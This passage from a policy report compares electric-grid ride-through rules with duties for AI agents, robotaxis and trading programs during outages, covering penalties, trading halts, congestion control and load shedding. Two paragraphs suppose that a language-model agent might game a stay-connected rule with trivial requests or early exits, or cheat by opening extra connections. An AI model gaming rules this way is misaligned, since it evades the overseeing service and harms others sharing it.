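| 50% | $100,000 |
| 5% | $1 million |

The saving also includes any spending on compliance that the owner avoids. Suppose the site needs a $2 million upgrade to ride through disturbances, and the upgrade would last for 40 of them. Avoiding the upgrade adds $50,000 to the saving per disturbance, which doubles every figure in the second column of the table.

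Better detection and larger fines can both satisfy the condition, but large fines might also persuade owners to keep equipment connected when it should leave. If the regulator wrongly penalizes 2 percent of justified exits, each justified exit has an expected cost of $20,000 with a $1 million fine, but only $2,000 with a $100,000 fine. Good recorders are therefore worth paying for, because they make a smaller fine sufficient and help owners prove that an exit was justified.

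In the earlier comparison of costs, a penalty of 20 aligned an agent's choice with the group's interest, assuming every early exit was penalized. If only a quarter were, the penalty would have to be 80.

### Who could enforce a rule on agents

Service operators and vehicle regulators already have versions of most of these tools:

| Purpose | Power grid | Software agents | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
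| Identify who is responsible | Registration | Account and access key | Operating permit |
| Set conditions in advance | Connection requirements | Access terms | Permit conditions |
| Check conduct | Audits and recordings | Request logs | Reports of stopped cars |
| Penalize violations | Fines | Lower rate limits or higher prices | Fines or limits on the fleet |
| Stop a dangerous participant | Disconnection | Revoked access key | Suspended permit |

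A cloud or payment service could require developers to follow its ride-through rule as a condition of access and ask for test results before issuing a key. Its logs would show which accounts stopped sending requests during a disturbance but not why, so the service would need the agent's own record to tell an early exit from a justified one.

Small penalties could be enough for software agents because detection is easier. Suppose a shopping agent makes 1,000 purchases a day, spread evenly, and earns 10 cents on each. It saves $2 by switching providers early in an outage. If the payment service detects and penalizes 80 percent of early switches, the penalty has to exceed $2.50 to deter switching. If the service halved the agent's request limit for two hours, the agent would make about 42 fewer purchases and lose $4.20.

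A rate limit works only if the agent cannot easily make the same purchases through another provider. If it can, it loses almost nothing, and a strict service may drive customers to a more lenient competitor. Rate limits are therefore most effective for services that are hard to replace, but those services also have the most power to impose unfair terms. For example, a payment company earns money when agents stay, so it has a reason to call a justified exit a violation. An independent body should therefore hear appeals.

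The Texas dispute over authority has a parallel here. A cloud service has a contract with the developer who holds the access key, but the developer's customers may choose the agent's settings. The service would have to hold the developer responsible for those settings or require the developer to pass the rule on to customers.

An access key identifies an account but not the client library an agent uses. To find agents that will react the same way to a disturbance, the service would have to require developers to disclose their libraries and settings, much as CLO-001 requires disclosure from data center owners.

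### California's rules for robotaxis

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a robotaxi company's permits, as it did with Cruise in October 2023. The state's April 2026 rules for driverless cars add three duties that bear directly on disturbances:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- When officials declare an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.
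- Companies must report vehicles that become immobilized.

The 30-second limit addresses Waymo's slow answers to first responders during the San Francisco blackout. To meet it, a company must staff for emergencies, not just ordinary days. If six calls arrive each minute during an emergency and each takes four minutes, an average of 24 staff will be on the phone at once. The limit shortens only the wait for an answer, not the time it then takes to move the car.

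The two-minute limit has a similar gap because it applies to the company's instruction to leave, not the car's departure. A car without a connection will not receive the instruction, and one waiting at a blocked intersection may be unable to follow it. Officials also have to recognize the emergency and mark the right area before the two minutes begin. In December 2025 some signals were dark by noon, but requests to Waymo's helpers did not surge until about 5 p.m., so an early order could have prevented much of the congestion.

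Reports of immobilized cars would give regulators the kind of evidence that Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors. For regulators to identify a shared cause, the reports would also need to include each car's software version, its last contact with the company and the reason it stopped.

None of the three duties limits how many cars may wait for help at once or how long a car may stand in a traffic lane. They apply more to the company's response after cars stop than to the decisions that make them stop.

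### China's permit freeze

China froze new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage of March 2026 and had lifted the freeze by July. Regulators can impose a freeze quickly, without knowing the cause of a stoppage, and it keeps fleets from growing while an unknown fault might affect them. But it leaves already permitted cars on the road and penalizes companies that had nothing to do with the stoppage. How much a company loses depends on how fast it hoped to expand, not on how its cars behaved.

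The freeze would also have been a poor incentive unless regulators told companies privately what they had to fix. Because Baidu did not disclose the cause, other companies could not check their own cars for the same fault. China's draft ban on relying on remote assistance for driving is more specific because it would address the suspected cause, a lost connection.

### General AI law and agent protocols

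The EU's AI Act covers part of the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. This mainly protects the people who depend on a particular system. The article does not regulate how long an agent must stay on a shared service or how many agents may switch to the same backup. A developer could satisfy it with a failover plan that works for one agent but overloads the backup when thousands use it.

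Agent protocols, the common formats for messages between agents and tools or other agents, also leave these choices to developers. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, recommend that software set a time limit for every request, then cancel the request and stop waiting when the limit passes. Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, has standard labels for failed and canceled tasks. Neither protocol sets a minimum time for agents to stay connected or a pace for their return.

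HTTP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, lets an overloaded server send a "Retry-After" header that tells a client how many seconds to wait. The client can ignore it, so to make the wait binding, a service has to require it in its access terms and penalize agents that return early.

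## How well the grid approach fits AI agents

The grid's ride-through standard relies on conditions that took decades to establish. Everyone can measure voltage and frequency, and manufacturers know roughly what their equipment can withstand. Most large plants are registered, keep the same settings for years and answer to an operator with legal authority. AI agents meet only some of these conditions, and how many depends on the system they share.

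### The grid's conditions, one by one

A shared measurement works for agents when the trouble is overload. A cloud service can publish the share of requests that fail, much as a grid operator can publish frequency. This measurement doesn't help when the service answers every request but the answers are wrong. An outdated price or conflicting instructions can disturb every agent that relies on them, even though no requests fail.

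The false frequency readings at Blue Cut were similarly misleading, but they could be checked against physics, because the frequency of a whole grid cannot fall by 3 hertz in a single cycle. No physical law limits how fast a share price can change, so agents have to compare independent sources. A must-stay region based only on failed requests could keep agents working with false data.

The grid's damage limits apply only loosely to AI agents. A manufacturer can test what voltage an inverter withstands, and the inverter's duty to stay connected has to end at that limit. Staying with a failing service seldom harms a software agent's hardware, and its owner usually loses only time or a sale. The must-stay region can therefore last much longer than a solar plant could tolerate, but its boundary has to be negotiated. Robotaxis and trading programs are exceptions because they can do serious harm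 if they keep operating during a failure. In August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

Legal authority to require certain behavior exists on roads and stock exchanges but is incomplete in the cloud. A grid operator can direct power plants with many different owners, but a cloud provider can bind only its own customers, and failover often moves load to a different company. Under the sample payment rule, the first service could penalize agents for leaving too soon, but nobody would have the authority to decide how many of them the second service should take.

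Registration is harder still, because the operator may not know who owns an agent. Stock exchanges once had this problem with "naked access", in which trading firms used a broker's connection but bypassed the broker's checks. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which advised the US regulators of futures and shares, supported a new rule requiring brokers to apply risk controls to these firms. Regulators could then hold a known firm responsible without registering every program. Cloud services can similarly hold the holder of an access key responsible, but this fails if someone steals the key or the service is open to all.

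The grid approach depends on stable settings, and this is the condition that agents meet least. A developer may change an agent's model, prompt and client library within a week, so disclosures and test results soon go out of date. Being easy to change also makes agents easier to repair. At the planned rate, adjusting Germany's 315,000 solar systems would have taken 29 to 37 months, whereas a developer might correct a retry limit in as many agents in a day. A bad update can spread just as quickly, so staged updates are worth the delay.

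Finally, an agent built on a language model might look for loopholes if its training or instructions reward it for finishing tasks quickly. An inverter cannot do this, though its owner can. The agent could send the first service a few trivial requests while moving the real work elsewhere, or leave just before a time limit began to apply. Fixed software outside the model's control can enforce the thresholds, and a good definition of useful work can help detect the trivial requests. But the grid standard offers little guidance on participants that reason about the rule, and financial markets offer more because traders have long reasoned about the rules that apply to them.

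### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Stock markets depend on market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn a small profit on the difference in price. Most are now computer programs. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, many of them paused or left the market while other investors were still trying to sell.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster.

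By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange held an auction to set a new price before trading resumed. The price stabilized and soon began to recover.

Individual shares traded at their worst prices around the same time and in the minutes that followed. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. *Spotlight* (2020), from SIFMA, a US trade association for brokers and banks, describes how market makers' systems first paused in response to the price movements. Fearing a wider problem, firms then offered worse prices, traded less or withdrew completely.

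Part of the disturbance came from how traders interpreted problems with their data. According to *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), fast traders thought it prudent to leave when they suspected problems with their data feeds. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee heard that delays in the public feed were a factor in many withdrawals, although the delays did not affect the prices at which trades took place. Many programs stayed off until senior staff had reviewed the situation and reset them by hand. Some of Virginia's data centers later needed manual resets too.

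The crash also involved a kind of failover. Some brokers normally fill their customers' orders themselves or send them to a chosen firm. At the peak of the crash, these firms did almost no trading of their own and redirected the orders to the exchanges, where buyers were already scarce.

However, a duty to stay would not have prevented the fall in the futures market. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed traders there did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, though a slower group of market makers did. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days studied, while one seller wanted to sell 75,000. Even when they stayed, they could not take on enough risk to absorb the whole order, and a rule requiring them to do so could have bankrupted some of them.

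### How trading halts work

US regulators responded partly by having exchanges stop trading for everyone at once. Under a trial rule from June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for at least five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, which continued even if buyers came back immediately.

A graduated system called "limit up-limit down" later addressed this weakness. It blocks only trades outside a band around the average price of the past five minutes. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

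Larger halts cover the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

A trading halt gives traders time to check suspicious data, and while it lasts, nobody can gain an advantage by leaving the market first. Halts suit agents that can all stop without causing physical harm. A grid operator cannot pause the grid, because customers always need electricity, and a city cannot simply freeze robotaxis in traffic.

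### The evidence on halts

The futures price rebounded after the five-second pause in 2010, but one episode is not enough to show that the pause caused the rebound. The market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body wrote the report with advice from large trading firms, so they were judging a system they had helped to run.

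Prices both rose and fell after the halts. On March 9, the S&P 500 recovered from a 7 percent loss to a 5.5 percent loss, then closed down 7.6 percent. On March 18, it fell further after trading resumed and later recovered. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased just after the halts. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

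The main objection to halts is that traders can anticipate them. Someone who expects to be unable to sell for 15 minutes has a reason to sell now, which pushes the price closer to the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) predicts it with a mathematical model and finds supporting evidence in trading data. As the market approached a trigger, prices became more volatile and trading increased.

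China may have experienced the magnet effect in January 2016, when it introduced a trading halt with a 5 percent threshold. The halt was triggered on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. But *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed and became less aggressive as prices neared a trigger. Both results may be right, because Clapham studied volatility interruptions while Chen and colleagues studied market-wide halts.

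Agents could anticipate a ride-through rule in the same way. If a duty to stay began only when 5 percent of requests failed, an agent might switch at 4 percent to avoid having to stay. The sample payment rule forbids this by requiring agents to operate normally below 5 percent too. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet study, also advises against tight thresholds in markets that are normally volatile. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen thinks regulators should look for direct signs of a malfunctioning market and not rely on price alone. A payment service could likewise check whether valid payments were completing before it stopped everyone because of unusual traffic.

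AI agents could also return in stages, as markets do. Since October 2020, futures on the main US share indexes have reopened five minutes before shares after a 15-minute halt, so traders have a recent price to work from. Exchanges rehearse the halts four times a year, and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended requiring important trading firms to join at least one rehearsal. Operators of software agents could rehearse a shared stop and return in the same way.

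### Quoting duties for market makers

In 2010, some market makers already had a duty to offer prices, but they could meet it with "stub quotes", which were offers to buy a share for a penny or sell it for $100,000 that nobody was meant to accept. When the genuine offers disappeared on May 6, some investors' orders were filled at these prices. These trades made up a significant portion of those that the exchanges later canceled.

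Stub quotes resemble momentary cessation on the grid, and the remedy was similar. The SEC (2010), the US regulator of share trading, announced rules requiring market makers to keep their offers within 8 percent of the best available price for large companies' shares during most of the day. The limit was 20 percent near the opening and close, and 30 percent for less-traded shares.

A market maker that quotes close to the best price may still not help in a crisis. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examines 148 sharp falls in French shares in 2013. When a fall affected one share or a few, market makers with a contractual duty bought from the sellers. When it spread to many shares, they started selling too, and slower traders without such a duty bought instead. The evidence on widespread falls comes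 from only two days, but it points to a serious weakness, because a market needs these firms most when many shares are falling.

The market makers' contracts help explain the result. They had to offer prices for at least 95 percent of the 510-minute trading session, so they could be absent for about 25 minutes. The typical fall lasted 9.5 minutes, so a firm could miss two whole falls in a day and still comply. A ride-through duty should apply to each disturbance separately, as it does under PRC-029-1, because a daily average allows participants to be absent when they are needed most.

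The reward was also small. The exchange paid market makers up to 0.0022 percent of each trade in which they supplied the standing offer, instead of charging them the normal fee of 0.0055 percent. On a purchase of €100,000, this was worth up to €7.70. The average fall of 1.35 percent would cost the buyer €1,350 if the price did not recover.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee doubted that duties to quote prices could work in extreme volatility, because the risks had been too great even in earlier decades. It suggested that payments for offering to trade could rise in turbulent markets. Duties of this kind suit a small number of identifiable agents that are paid to supply something others need. They would make little sense for an ordinary shopping agent, which has no special privileges to lose.

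### How internet congestion control works

The internet relies instead on computers slowing down together without any operator telling them to. Data travels in small packets through shared routers. When packets arrive faster than a router can forward them, they wait in a queue, and the router discards new ones once the queue is full.

TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion. A sending computer limits how many packets it has in transit at once. In the classic version, it tests for spare capacity by raising this limit by one packet after each round trip without a loss. After a loss, it halves the limit to shorten the queue of waiting packets.

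This method also tends to share capacity fairly. Suppose two connections share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and both lose a packet whenever their total reaches 100. One starts at 80 and the other at 20:

| Moment | Connection A | Connection B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first loss | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Just after both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| At the second loss, 25 round trips later | 65 | 35 | 30 |
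| Just after both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| At the third loss | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

Each cut halves the difference, while the equal increases leave it unchanged. Neither computer needs to know that the other exists.

### Why a convention with little enforcement has lasted

The internet once collapsed because it lacked congestion control. Van Jacobson reported in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) that in October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers were resending packets into a network that was already full, much like agents in a retry storm. Jacobson and colleagues changed the software in a widely used operating system, and internet standards soon required the new behavior.

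The internet has since grown enormously without a general collapse of this kind, which is strong practical evidence for the method, though faster links and better routers also helped. No regulator fines people whose computers don't slow down. The convention has lasted largely because a few operating systems include it and most users never change it. Shared defaults, which caused trouble among inverters, spread a helpful response here.

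Cheating is easy, though. If a link gives every connection an equal share, a user who opens ten connections gets about 91 percent of the capacity when competing with a user who opens one. Newer congestion control methods can also be unfair without anyone meaning to cheat. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) found that one connection using BBR, a method developed at Google, could take about 40 percent of a link it shared with as many as 16 conventional connections. An equal share among 17 connections would have been about 6 percent.

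Congestion control suits large numbers of small agents that place demand on a system and can slow down by degrees. Their client libraries could treat a "too many requests" refusal as TCP treats a lost packet. If a service lost half its capacity, 1,000 agents that each halved their request rate would bring the load back within the limit, without a register or broadcast. But a solar plant that halved its output during a shortage would make the shortage worse, and a robotaxi in a traffic lane cannot halve the space it takes up. The method also cannot detect false data, which may arrive on time.

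An AI agent may be more likely to cheat than an ordinary computer. An instruction to finish a job as fast as possible gives the agent a reason to open more connections. If it can write its own code for sending requests, it does not have to use a library that slows down by default. The service therefore needs some way to limit agents that do not slow down.

### The case for protection by the service itself

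Many engineers would go further and argue that a service should never depend on its clients behaving well, because clients contain bugs and attackers ignore rules. The service's operator, meanwhile, can change its own software without anyone's permission. On this view, ride-through duties for agents are a poor substitute for a service that can survive whatever they send.

In the example of two services and ten agents, B would have kept serving eight agents after A failed if it had turned two away. That is the best possible result, and it requires no agent to hold back. A service has three main ways to protect itself.

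**Rate limits** cap how many requests each account may send. They stop a single runaway agent but don't prevent overload from many agents that each stay within their limit. If 1,000 accounts may each send five requests a second, a service that can handle 1,250 a second can still receive 5,000. The service could set limits low enough to rule this out, but then most of its capacity would go unused on ordinary days.

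**Load shedding**, or turning away excess requests, limits the total number a service accepts, which separate rate limits do not. But each rejection also takes some work. Suppose a service can serve 1,000 requests a second, and rejecting a request takes a tenth of the work of serving it. If 5,000 requests arrive each second, the service can serve only about 556, because rejecting the others uses the rest of its capacity. At 10,000, it can serve none. With a simple filter that reduces the work of rejection to a hundredth of the work of serving, it could serve about 960 of the 5,000. Good engineering can therefore help a service withstand much more excess traffic, but the service still benefits if clients back off.

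**Isolation** keeps one customer's trouble from affecting others. Suppose a service has eight servers and assigns each customer two of them, which allows 28 possible pairs. If a customer's agents crash both of its servers, only customers with the same pair, about 1 in 28, lose all service. If the servers were divided into four fixed pairs instead, 1 in 4 customers would lose all service. Customers who shared only one of the failed servers can use their other one if it can handle the extra load.

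These methods handle excess requests well but cannot keep participants from leaving. An exchange can reject excess orders, but that does not create buyers. A city cannot remove a stalled car as easily as a server drops a request. Protection can also cause an outage. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a 2025 failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. A permissions change produced duplicate entries in a valid file, and a program rejected the file because it exceeded a size limit.

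### Safe agents and safe systems

Research on multi-agent risk gives another reason not to rely on the service alone. Reid and colleagues argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Several of the failures they describe can occur without an overload. Agents may reinforce one another's errors, misunderstand what others know, or lose information as they pass it along. If such agents sent a service a modest number of well-formed requests, the service would have no excess load to shed.

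In the SiliconANGLE article, an executive at Cisco, which sells monitoring tools, describes a hypothetical failure. One agent doubles a database's capacity, another treats the extra capacity as waste and starts removing it, and a third sends more traffic to the database. The database fails within two minutes. Limits on outside clients would not have helped, because the agents that caused the failure were managing the service. A rule that only one agent may change the capacity at a time, and must then wait to observe the effect, might have prevented the failure.

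Still, this does not mean that every agent needs a duty to stay. Reid and colleagues identify ways in which groups can fail, not how often they do, and they consider only agents that one organization controls. Their argument shows that testing agents separately cannot establish that the group is safe, but not whether it is best to change the agents, the service or the connections between them.

Protection against overload should start with the service, because its operator can act alone and the protection also covers unregistered agents. Rules for agents are most valuable where the service has no equivalent defense, such as when an agent's departure removes supply, leaves an obstacle or sends a large load to someone else.

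### What each setting can adopt

| Element of the grid model | Robotaxis | Agents calling cloud services | Trading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to stay | Keep driving if safe, otherwise clear the lane | Large customers only | Paid market makers only |
| Conduct during a disturbance | Limited wait for help, then a fallback | Fewer requests, urgent work first | Usable offers near the best price |
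| Exits | Danger to people, or an authorized order to stop | Compromise, irreversible loss or a stop instruction | The same, plus losses that threaten the firm |
| Return | In stages, area by area | Gradual, at random times | After an auction |
| Enforcement | Operating permit | Access terms | Exchange rules and the sponsoring broker |

Robotaxis are legally the closest to the grid. A few known companies run them under permits that a regulator can suspend, and every car can be identified. Regulators can therefore adopt the grid's registration, design tests, event records and penalties almost unchanged. The voltage table has no direct counterpart, because the main concern is whether a stopped car blocks the road.

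A robotaxi company can also protect its own shared service, the human helpers, by shedding load. In the earlier example, ten helpers answered 20 requests a minute while 25 arrived. If the company capped the queue at 20 cars, or a one-minute wait, the queue would fill in four minutes. After that, about five cars a minute would have to use their fallback. Smith warns that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers would alone, and that a company may struggle to clear a jam if it treats each car as independent.

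Agents that call cloud services need much less of the grid model. Most are small, and their owners may be unknown, so load shedding and a congestion-control convention in client libraries would cover them with little effort. A duty to stay is worth enforcing only on customers large enough to endanger a substitute service by switching to it. Regulators similarly started with the larger sites when they extended the grid rules to data centers.

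When an agent's duties depend on its size, agents that share settings should be counted together. Suppose a substitute service has room for 20 percent more load. A customer that would add 0.01 percent by switching needs no duties of its own, but one that would add 15 percent should have to disclose its failover plan and move in stages. If 2,000 of the small customers use a library that would switch them all to the substitute at once, together they would add 20 percent and use all the spare capacity. Requiring the library's maintainer to add random delays and several possible substitutes would be simpler than supervising 2,000 customers.

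For trading agents, the exchange is already a strong operator, since it can identify its members, record their orders and stop them all together. When prices are suspect, halting trading works better than a duty to stay in the market. Paid market makers can accept that duty if their contract includes a measure of their conduct in each disturbance, higher pay for the added risk and a limit on how much they must buy. The exchange would also need to know the loss at which each firm's program stops trading. If ten market makers hold similar positions and each stops after losing $5 million, the exchange should plan for all ten to stop at once.
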